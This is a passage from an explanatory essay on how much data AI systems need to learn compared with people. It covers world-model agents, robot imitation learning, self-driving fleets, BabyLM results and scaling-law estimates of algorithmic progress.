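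EfficientZero uses its model mainly to plan the next move, whereas DreamerV3 uses its model as a place to practise. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3's three networks, which are trained together. The world model learns from recorded play to predict what each action leads to, the critic estimates the total future reward from each state, and the actor chooses the actions.

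In training, the program picks a moment from the recordings and runs the actor from there inside the world model for about 16 steps. The world model supplies the states and rewards, and the critic estimates the rewards that would come after the last step. The actor then becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic estimated. In the real game, the actor chooses its actions without searching ahead.

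The imagined sequences are short because errors build up. If each predicted step had a 1 percent chance of going wrong, a sequence of 16 steps would be entirely right 85 percent of the time, but a sequence of 100 steps only 37 percent. An agent may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, for example by walking through a wall that the model fails to treat as solid.

DreamerV3 was the first agent to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks. To find one, a player has to gather wood and stone, build better and better tools, and dig deep underground. Every agent the team trained found a diamond within 100 million steps. At Minecraft's 20 steps per second, that is about 1,400 hours of play, whereas an experienced person takes about 20 minutes. The team had made breaking blocks easier, because the agents struggled to hold a key down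 long enough.

Extra computing power can reduce the experience needed. In tests of DreamerV3 versions with 12 million to 400 million parameters, the larger ones needed fewer game steps to learn and reached higher scores. Training more on each recorded step also helped.

### Dreamer 4 learns from recordings alone

A partly trained robot can be dangerous, so some developers would like to finish training before running real trials. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tested this approach in Minecraft with Dreamer 4, an agent that never played the game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of video of paid players, paired with their mouse and keyboard actions.

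The agent's world model first learned to predict the video. The agent then learned to imitate the players, and finally practised inside the world model. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90 percent of the time and an iron one 29 percent of the time. It found diamonds in 0.7 percent of games, or about seven. No earlier agent had found diamonds without playing the game in training.

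Hafner's team says that Dreamer 4 used a hundredth as much data as an earlier OpenAI agent and did far better. The OpenAI agent learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, for which another program had guessed the players' actions. But an agent that only imitated Dreamer 4's 2,541 hours of recordings also beat the OpenAI agent, so better data and newer methods account for part of the hundredfold reduction in data. Practice in imagination improved the results further, especially for the hardest items.

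The team also trained the world model on all the video but with the matching actions for only the first 100 hours, about 4 percent. This matters because the web has a huge amount of video but almost no record of the key presses or muscle movements behind it. The researchers measured how closely the model's predictions matched real video, on a scale where 0 percent is a model trained with no actions and 100 percent is one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, it scored 85 percent on a comparison of pixels and 100 percent on a comparison of visual structure. With 10 hours, it scored 53 and 75 percent.

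The result measures how well the model predicts. The agent that found diamonds had learned from all the recorded actions, and the team didn't test how well an agent trained with only 100 hours of them would play. The model could also carry actions over to new surroundings. With actions only from Minecraft's ordinary world, it scored 76 and 80 percent in two others, a land of lava and one of black towers, which it had seen only in video without recorded actions.

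### Does imagined practice count?

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, argues that imagined practice should be counted too. If AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the other 40 million internally, he would find that interesting, but he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

Whether imagined experience should count depends on what the count is for. A developer with one robot cares about real trials, because imagined ones break nothing and can run on many processors at once. For that developer, replacing a thousand real grasps with a million imagined ones is well worth it. But someone who wants to know how much a method learns from each experience should count both. An agent that imagines 32 states before each of 100,000 real decisions goes through 3.2 million imagined states, not including any practice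 in training.

Imagined practice can't supply facts missing from the recordings, such as how easily wet glass slips. Text that a language model generates for its own training has the same limit.

### Robots that learn by imitation

Robot developers avoid much trial and error by showing the robot what to do. In imitation learning, a person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and a network learns to predict the person's movements from the camera images. Each recorded performance, called a demonstration, gives the network a correct movement at every moment, whereas a reward may arrive only at the end of the task.

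In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how many demonstrations a robot needs to learn one task. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and tested the resulting programs in more than 15,000 runs on real robots. The tasks included pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat, facing forward.

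The gap between the robot's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power of the number of different settings and objects in the training data. More demonstrations in the same setting with the same object soon stopped helping. With eight settings, each with its own object, performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations in total, and with 32 settings at about 1,600. The team therefore recommends collecting about 50 demonstrations in each of as many settings as possible.

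| Task | Success in new settings with new objects |
|---|---|
| Placing a mouse | 92.5% |
| Unplugging a charger | 90% |
| Folding a towel | 87.5% |
| Pouring water | 85% |

These results come from 32 settings with 50 demonstrations each. Four people collected the data for the charger and the towel in one afternoon. Each figure is based on only about 40 trials, so the differences between tasks could be due to chance.

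Getting from good to nearly perfect takes far more data. With 32 settings, the robot scored 0.93 out of 1 for placing the mouse, with partial credit for each stage. The curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 settings, or about 60,000 demonstrations at the same number per setting. Nobody has tested that prediction, and the curve was fitted to six points.

The 1,600 demonstrations also weren't enough by themselves. The team started with DINOv2, a vision network that Meta had pretrained on 142 million images, and fine-tuned it for the task. The fine-tuned network scored 0.90 on pouring water. The same network scored 0.03 when it started from random parameters, and 0 when its pretrained parameters were frozen.

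### Pretraining for many tasks

Lin's team trained a separate program for each task. Other developers pretrain one network on many tasks and robots, then fine-tune it. Open X-Embodiment, an early shared dataset, combined more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. In 2024, the company Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model on public data and about 10,000 hours of its own robot data. Fine-tuning took about 5 hours of demonstrations for the simplest tasks and 100 hours or more for the hardest.

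In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics model succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on seven of eight short new tasks after training on at most 100 demonstrations of each. Recording the demonstrations for each task took between 15 minutes and an hour. For long tasks that require dexterity, such as folding an origami fox, the team collected 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations per task. Like language models, robot models need little data to learn a new task that closely resembles their pretraining data.

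Pretraining datasets for robots are growing fast. In November 2025, the company Generalist announced GEN-0, a model trained on 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects, and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. Recording 10,000 hours a week would take about 250 people working full time.

Variety matters in these larger systems too. In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. After training in about 100 homes, it did nearly as well as a version that had also trained in the test homes. Only about 400 hours of its data came from mobile robots doing household tasks. Most of the rest came from other robots, from people's spoken instructions and from the web.

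### Self-driving cars

Andrej Karpathy was running computer vision at Tesla when he wrote *Software 2.0*, which predicted that neural networks would replace much hand-written code. This has since largely happened in driving software. At first, neural networks picked out lanes, signs and other cars, and hand-written code decided how to steer and brake. Version 12 of Tesla's driver assistance software reached customers in early 2024. According to its release notes, a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of the hand-written code for city streets.

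Tesla can train by imitation because its customers' cars record camera footage and the driver's actions. By 2026, those cars had driven about 10 billion miles with the software in control and a person supervising, according to the LessWrong essay Byrnes was commenting on. One car driving nonstop at 30 miles an hour would take about 38,000 years to cover that distance. A person learns to drive with a few dozen hours of practice, after years of other experience.

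Most of those miles are of little use for training, because one quiet mile of motorway is much like another. In a 2021 talk, Karpathy said his team used 221 triggers to find useful clips for a network that judged distance and speed. One trigger saved a clip when the camera and radar gave conflicting readings. After several rounds of training the network and collecting its failures, the team had a million clips of about ten seconds each, or about 2,800 hours. The method resembles active learning, with the fleet's footage as the pool of unlabelled examples.

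Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. Tesla relies on cameras alone, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that other kinds of sensor are indispensable. The LessWrong essay reports that both companies also train in learned simulators, as Dreamer does. Waymo's simulator is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive video, and produces matching readings from cameras and from lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Waymo has trained its driving software on billions of simulated miles. A simulator can repeat dangerous events, such as a child running into the road, without putting anybody at risk.

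The essay suggests that driving software also needs so much data because the finished network has to fit in the car. The computer in recent Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. Under the Chinchilla formula, a smaller model needs more data to reach the same loss. But that formula describes models trained on text, and developers have published too little about their driving networks to show how much less data a larger one would need.

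### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to its September 2026 safety figures. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that, by the company's count, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%. Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

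These are Waymo's own calculations, but an independent study also found that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Deaths are so rare that even this record is barely long enough to judge them. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car does at least as well, the number of miles *n* without a death must satisfy

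$$e^{-1.09\,n/10^8} \le 0.05$$

which gives about 275 million miles. If there are any deaths, the test takes longer, and a major change to the software raises the question of whether the old miles still count.

A self-driving car can also perform well on average but have a serious weakness in a rare situation. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from operating on its freeways. Three of the company's cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The state's motor vehicle department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because such incidents kept happening (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

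Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second halt to freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Any one car rarely encounters a freeway closure, and a closure may involve cones, signs, trucks with flashing lights or a patrol car weaving across the lanes, at any hour and in any weather. A programmer can easily write a rule against entering a closed road, but the software still has to recognise that the road is closed. Waymo's cars share software, so a gap in its training can affect every car that meets the same situation.

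Waymo had already tried to fix this problem after its cars drove into construction zones in May 2026. KQED reports that restrictions and corrective measures followed. The new incidents in November suggest that these changes didn't cover enough kinds of closures. Waymo can simulate more closures, but it first has to know which details matter, and the simulator has to reproduce them accurately.

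## Do people learn from far less data than machines?

A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, takes in about 200 million words by the age of 18. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 75,000 times as many. The developers of the leading models don't publish how many tokens they train on, but Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts the totals at tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times the person's word count, 100 trillion would be 500,000 times, and 200 trillion would be a million times. Converting the person's words to tokens would lower these ratios by about a quarter.

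None of these ratios measures data efficiency, because the person and the model don't reach the same level. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer more questions about law and chemistry than any school-leaver. The ratio also grows whenever developers train on more text, even if their methods are no less efficient. It was only about 1,500 for GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the gap at 1,000 to 10,000 times, which is already too low for Llama 3.

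The choice of what to count matters even more. The table uses 40 trillion tokens for the model, about the highest figure any developer has published.

| What counts as data | Person | Model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, to age 18 | 200 million words | 40 trillion tokens | model gets 200,000 times as much |
| Language, to about age 13 | 100 million words | 40 trillion tokens | model gets 400,000 times as much |
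| All the senses, to adulthood (Patel's estimate) | tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | 40 trillion tokens | model gets roughly 100 to 4,000 times as much |
| Signals from the eyes, to age 12 | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 1.6 × 10^14 bits | person gets 15 times as much |

The last row comes from a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about 10 bits per second. Over 200 million waking seconds, that makes 2 × 10^15 bits for one eye. The essay adds only a fifth for the second eye, because the two see much the same thing, which brings the total to 2.4 × 10^15 bits. It converts bits to tokens at about 4 bits per token of text.

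### Is the gap real?

Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in June 2026 that people do learn from far less data than models, and that developers have done little to narrow the gap. He thinks models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data and used computing power to produce it. For each new skill, hundreds of experts write examples and marking schemes, even for a job as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. A student might do a textbook exercise once or twice, whereas a model in reinforcement learning attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

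Patel also points out that openly released models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. He takes this short gap as a sign that data drives progress, because rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't see its training methods. The short gap is weak evidence, because many developers publish their methods and engineers take what they know to new employers.

The LessWrong essay argues that most of the gap disappears in a fair comparison. The usual comparisons are between adults with years of experience and networks that start from random parameters, or between children who see and touch things and models that only read. The author expects known methods, such as learned simulators, synthetic data and larger models, to close most of the remaining gap, though they usually need more computing power.

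Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that a fair comparison is hard to make, but that the brain still gets much more out of its data than current neural networks do. He expects the explanation to be a learning algorithm nobody has found yet. In *More learning, less data*, Albert Gu, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly says human learning shows that some better algorithm, objective, architecture or combination of these must exist.

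### Evolution and the genome

One objection to the comparison is that evolution "pretrained" the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. It has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it can store at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which allows a whole byte per letter.) A model with 5 trillion parameters, his estimate for a leading one, takes up 10 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, about 13,000 times the 0.75 gigabytes in the genome.

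This rules out a genome that stores the brain's finished connections. But a prior can be short and still save a lot of data. In the earlier example with eight kinds of object, the assumption that at most one property matters takes one sentence to state, and it reduced the labels needed from eight to three. Patel himself suggests that evolution found good settings and objectives for learning, which would be a short prior.

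The LessWrong essay discusses what evolution could have supplied. One candidate is a better rule for changing the connections between nerve cells. According to the essay, there is little evidence for this, because the brain's rule has to work with slow, noisy cells, and the computer imitations researchers have tried do no better than ordinary training. Another candidate is a set of built-in rewards, such as hunger, pain and curiosity. Curiosity rewards do help game-playing agents, but the essay reports that Byrnes doubts rewards explain much of the gap.

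Patel also replies that evolution can't explain why a model needs so much data for each additional skill after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. The LessWrong essay counters that a model can often use unfamiliar software correctly after reading its documentation once. Both are right, but about different kinds of learning. A model learns quickly from documentation in its prompt but needs it again next time, and lasting learning still takes many examples.

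### Sight, hearing and touch

If the signals from the eyes count, a child gets more data than any language model. Patel and Byrnes both answer that people blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99 percent of the data the senses send to the brain. If so, a blind child would get less than a hundredth of a sighted child's total, or about 2.4 × 10^13 bits by the age of 12, which is roughly a seventh of what the model gets from text. Since blind children still learn to speak and reason, the volume of visual data can't be what makes human learning efficient.

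Byrnes extends the argument to deafblind people, and adds that a fair count should include the images that many models train on. Neither he nor Patel cites a study. Patel says that deaf people who sign and read take in far less language than hearing people. This is doubtful because sign languages are full languages, and a child with fluent signing parents may get as much language as a hearing child.

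The argument also leaves out the information blind children get from handling objects, moving around and asking questions. A commenter on the essay made the related point that people can look for information they lack and have their mistakes corrected, whereas a model in pretraining reads whatever text comes next. Active learning shows that a small amount of data chosen by the learner can be far more useful than a large random sample.

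### The teenager who learns to drive

Patel's most familiar example is a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. He says that even counting the teenager's previous 16 years, this is 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed.

The ratio depends on which miles are counted. By age 16, a teenager has been awake for about 93,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, the 10 billion miles that Tesla's customers have driven with its software would take about 333 million hours, or 3,600 times as long, which is within Patel's range. But Tesla trains on only a small selection of the footage from those miles. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would take about 9 million hours at the same speed, roughly 100 times the teenager's total. Including Waymo's simulated miles would make the ratio considerably higher.

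Byrnes agreed that the teenager's earlier life has to count, but proposed a stricter test in which a developer gives a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. He argued that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he reasoned, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

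The essay estimated a 60 percent chance, roughly, that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari-playing agent, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. That version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of a Tesla's computer. Two years of driving is still hundreds of times more than 30 hours, and the essay acknowledged that some ideas are missing. Nobody has run either experiment. Byrnes's argument is stronger for now because it rests on what developers have failed to do, although car companies would also have had little reason to invest in a system too large for a car.

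### What players know before they start

In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much people rely on prior knowledge by disguising a simple video game. In the ordinary version, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, and fetches a key to open a door. In other versions, the team drew these objects as plain blocks, added decoy blocks, hid which surfaces could hold the player, made identical things look different, or turned the game on its side.

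Each version of the game had the same underlying rules. People finished the ordinary version in under 2 minutes, but took more than 20 when the team hid the main clues about objects together. They moved almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising which moves worked. A learning agent with curiosity rewards, tested on a smaller game of the same kind, was hardly affected by most of the changes, because it had started without the knowledge they made useless, such as that ladders are for climbing. It did slow down when identical things looked different.

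So prior knowledge made people at least ten times faster in this game. The true effect is probably larger, because no disguise could remove everything the players knew. For example, they still expected objects to stay where they were and the same key to do the same thing each time.

This explains why adults learn a new game so quickly, but not how they acquired the knowledge they rely on, most of it in childhood. Developers would like to give models a similar head start without more text. Beinborn (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, trained models on music, artificial grammars and cellular automata before training them on language. This lowered their loss on language, but less efficiently than more text would have, and it didn't reliably improve their scores on language tests. Music may be the wrong kind of experience, since a model can't learn about everyday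 objects such as ladders and keys from it.

### Would a much larger model be enough?

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain is very large. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that a leading model has 5 trillion parameters. The LessWrong essay puts these figures at 150 trillion and 10 trillion. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is only a guess, the brain is 15 to 20 times larger than a leading model.

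Patel answers that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data. The Chinchilla formula allows a check. Let *P* = *A*/*N*^α be the loss caused by limited size and *Q* = *B*/*D*^β the loss caused by limited data. Training computation is proportional to *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed budget can make the model 1 percent larger by using 1 percent less data. This lowers *P* by about α percent and raises *Q* by about β percent. At the best division of the budget, the two changes cancel:

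$$\alpha P = \beta Q, \quad\text{so}\quad P = \frac{0.28}{0.34}\,Q \approx 0.82\,Q$$

In an infinitely large model, *P* is zero. The loss caused by limited data can then rise from *Q* to *P* + *Q*, or 1.82*Q*, without changing the total. If *D*′ is the smaller amount of data that produces this loss,

$$\left(\frac{D}{D'}\right)^{\beta} = 1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

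Patel's figure is about right. The other constants drop out, so the ratio doesn't depend on the size of the budget. It can't depend much on β either, because with α at 0.34 the ratio is always below e^(1/α), or about 19. A ratio of 50,000 would require an α below 0.1.

Two things could weaken this conclusion. Many models are trained on more text than the formula recommends, and these have more to gain from extra size. The formula also leaves out the interaction between size and data that Xu and colleagues found. Their formula, SoftQ, includes it and allows the same calculation. To reach the same loss in SoftQ, *s* + *t* must stay the same, and the exponents are about 0.80 for size and 0.70 for data. The table shows how many times less data an infinitely large model would need.

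| Model to match | Original Chinchilla constants | Corrected constants | SoftQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best division of the budget | 8.5 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 12 | 33 | 39 |

When a model's budget is divided in the best way, the interaction makes extra size less useful as a substitute for data. It makes little difference for Llama 3, but the figure of 39 is a very long extrapolation, because Xu's team fitted SoftQ to at most 400 million tokens. Every figure in the table is far below 75,000, so although size may account for part of the gap, these formulas leave most of it unexplained.

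Readers of Patel's essay objected that loss is the wrong measure. People are much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so a person and a model with the same loss would not have the same abilities. A small reduction in loss might also greatly improve the learning of new tasks. The formulas can't rule this out, but the transfer results of Hernandez and colleagues suggest a modest benefit. Their formula predicts that the same pretraining would replace about three times as much Python data for a model 20 times larger.

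Making a model larger also does little for subjects missing from its data. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 88 billion tokens restricted to what American elementary schools teach, about 700 times as much language as an 11-year-old has taken in at Patel's rate. Going from 0.6 billion to 5 billion parameters improved the models' work on the school material and on problems slightly beyond it, but hardly helped with more advanced problems. Reinforcement learning and examples in the prompt didn't help with those either. Children also need teaching to get beyond elementary school, so this is not a difference between them and the models.

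### The BabyLM challenge

A more direct test is to give a model about as much language as a child hears. Kim and colleagues came close to that amount with their 200 million tokens, but they compared models only with other models. The BabyLM challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, also compares models with people.

Entrants in its main track, Strict, may use at most 100 million words, about what a child has heard by the age of 13. The Strict-Small track allows 10 million. Teams can choose their own text or use the organisers' collection. The Strict version of that collection contains 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from an encyclopedia in simple English, and about 9 million from conversations.

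Since 2025, the organisers have also limited repetition. A Strict model may process at most a billion words, equivalent to ten passes through a full dataset. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for the limit: no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times, and the 2024 results had favoured teams with the resources to run more passes.

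The best-known test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "many girls laugh" and "many girls laughs". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Other tests cover everyday knowledge, keeping track of which objects are in which box, and answering questions about a passage. A separate score measures human likeness, for example by checking whether people read more slowly at words to which the model gives a low probability.

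The 2025 contest received 32 models. Many teams tried curriculum learning, but new training objectives and architectures did better. A diffusion model got the best language score in the Strict track. The best score in Strict-Small went to a model that was trained mostly on the hidden words that were hardest for it to predict. One baseline was GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones.

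| Model in 2025 | Language score, 100 million words | Language score, 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 design | 55.4 | 49.1 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 63.0 | 57.3 |
| Winning entry | 58.4 | 58.3 |

No new entry in the Strict track beat the previous year's winner. Still, GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words did better than the ordinary design trained on 100 million, so on these tests a better method improved results more than a tenfold increase in text did.

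On BLiMP, some models did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A network can therefore learn basic grammar from roughly as many words as a child hears, though it reads them up to ten times. On GLUE, a set of tasks that require understanding what sentences mean, all the entries fell short of both Llama and people. Charpentier and colleagues also describe research by Raha Askari and colleagues, who found that models trained on 100 million words were far behind children at recognising when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation.

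The small models also can't learn from examples in a prompt. The organisers had hoped to replace fine-tuning with prompts, but gave up because the models had been trained on too little text. They cite evidence that induction heads, the components that continue patterns from earlier text, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is at least 12 times as much language as a person takes in by adulthood. This weakens the LessWrong essay's case, because its best examples of quick learning come from models that had already been trained on far more language than any person takes in.

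### BabyLM in 2026

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 contest had added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. Progress on the English tests has been gradual. The best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in May was 80.75 percent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes a model that learns how to divide words into pieces during training, instead of using a fixed list of pieces. Learning the divisions raised the model's BLiMP score from 74.0 to 78.2 percent. But it tracked the objects in boxes correctly only 22.3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

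Everyday knowledge also remains a weakness. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 59.5 percent on one test of it, the highest in the Strict track at the time of writing. Guessing would score 50 percent. The paper's two best entries ranked sixth and seventh of 55.

Edman and Fraser's *Qwenfant* (2026) led the new multilingual track when they submitted it. They had an Alibaba model shorten the English training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. That model had learned from far more than 100 million words, so some of its knowledge may have reached Qwenfant. But most of the improvement came from simply joining short pieces of text into blocks of 512 words, which raised the average score from 39.5 to 45.8. Adding the shortened and translated text raised it to 48.5. A larger model that reads one character at a time reached 50.2.

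A separate contest for Chinese had a similar limit of 102 million words. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team also trained its model to predict pinyin, the spelling of Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters. A Chinese child hears words years before learning the characters, so written text alone leaves out information the child has.

Some researchers therefore train on sound instead of text. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) reports that a network trained on recordings of a thousand days of infants' surroundings gained vocabulary at the same rate as real children. Such a network may still learn words in a different order from children. In the relational attention experiments, the 18-layer model learned words in an order with no reliable relation to children's,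 and the standard baseline tended slightly towards the reverse order.

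## Is the amount of data needed falling over time?

The amount of data needed to reach a fixed result has fallen in the fields where researchers have measured it, but the amount developers use has risen.

| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 300 billion |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | about 15 trillion |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | about 36 trillion |

Qwen3 used 120 times as much text as GPT-3, which means the amount grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets in general grow by a factor of 3.7 a year. Public text alone can't sustain this growth for long, and Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use it up around 2028.

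Pretraining totals also leave out a growing part of the data. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering chips and AI, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from further training, mainly reinforcement learning.

### Why savings don't reduce the total

Suppose a new method makes each token as useful as *q* tokens were before. A developer could reach the old result with 1/*q* of the text, but a developer competing to have the best model would rather have a better result. The new method replaces *D*, the number of training tokens, with *qD* in the Chinchilla formula, whose two exponents are almost equal in the corrected fit. For a computing budget *C*, the best amount of text is then

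$$D \propto \sqrt{\frac{C}{q}}$$

so the amount of text falls only if *q* grows faster than the computing budget. Pretraining budgets have been quadrupling every year, which by itself doubles the text. Even if better methods made each token three times as useful every year, developers would still use about 15 percent more text each year.

The amount of data developers actually use has grown faster than that. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, while many later developers used far more than the Chinchilla ratio of 20.

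### Measuring the data needed for a fixed result

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, used published training curves to compare how much experience each new method needed to reach a given score. On Atari games, the amount needed halved every 10 to 18 months. On tasks that involve controlling a simulated body, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the agent received exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months when the agent worked from images.

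The amount of data needed to learn Atari games continued to fall. EfficientZero, in 2021, needed about 1/500 as much data as DQN did in 2015. At that rate, the amount needed halved about every nine months, although DQN was a weak baseline.

In the BabyLM contest, a small language model called GPT-BERT needed at most a tenth as much data as an ordinary design. For large language models, most estimates measure savings in computing power rather than data.

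### Estimates of software progress

Researchers use "software progress" or "algorithmic progress" for the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and data become more effective every year. If *T_N* is the time in which parameters become twice as effective and *T_D* the same for data, the time for computing power is

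$$T_C = \left(\frac{1}{T_N}+\frac{1}{T_D}\right)^{-1}$$

The estimated *T_C* was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3. That is nearly a threefold gain every year, or about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023.

The same *T_C* is compatible with very different savings in data. If data became twice as effective every 12 months and parameters every 28, or the reverse, *T_C* would be 8.4 months. In the study's preferred fit, better use of data accounted for 17 percent of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, better use of parameters for 2 percent, and larger models and datasets for the rest. But Anson Ho, the study's first author, acknowledged in a 2026 review for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse the split between data and parameters. The method also can't separate better use of data from improvements in the data itself.

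Ho's review collects estimates made in two ways. Some researchers fit a statistical formula, as he had done. Others pick a level of performance and plot how much computing power successive models needed to reach it. The second method can give absurd results when it compares only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth as much computing power to train. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of about 244 million in a year.

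Including their error ranges, the estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent range of twofold to 50-fold. He takes seriously Parker Whitfill's objection that the 2024 study treated all developers as having equally good methods at any one time. Correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Similar figures can measure different things. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found an improvement of about threefold a year, but it was a fall in the cost of running a finished model.

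### What the 22,000-fold gain consists of

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They replaced the improvements in a small modern language model with older methods and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. The tested changes included the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. All the changes together reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9 on small models.

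But the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The team extended the trend to the typical training budget of a notable model in 2023 and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352. Moving to the Chinchilla ratio contributed another factor of 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. This is a very long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 budget was more than 100,000 times larger than any the team used for LSTMs.

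If the result holds, much of the measured progress came from using two old ideas at increasing scale. A series of ever larger transformers seems to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but shows only a one-time gain when compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size.

The Chinchilla ratio also shows why a saving in computing power is little evidence of a saving in data. Earlier advice had been to build larger models and train them on relatively little text. Under the new ratio, smaller models trained on more text reached the same loss with less computation. This counts as software progress, although it increased the amount of data needed.

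### Better data or better algorithms?

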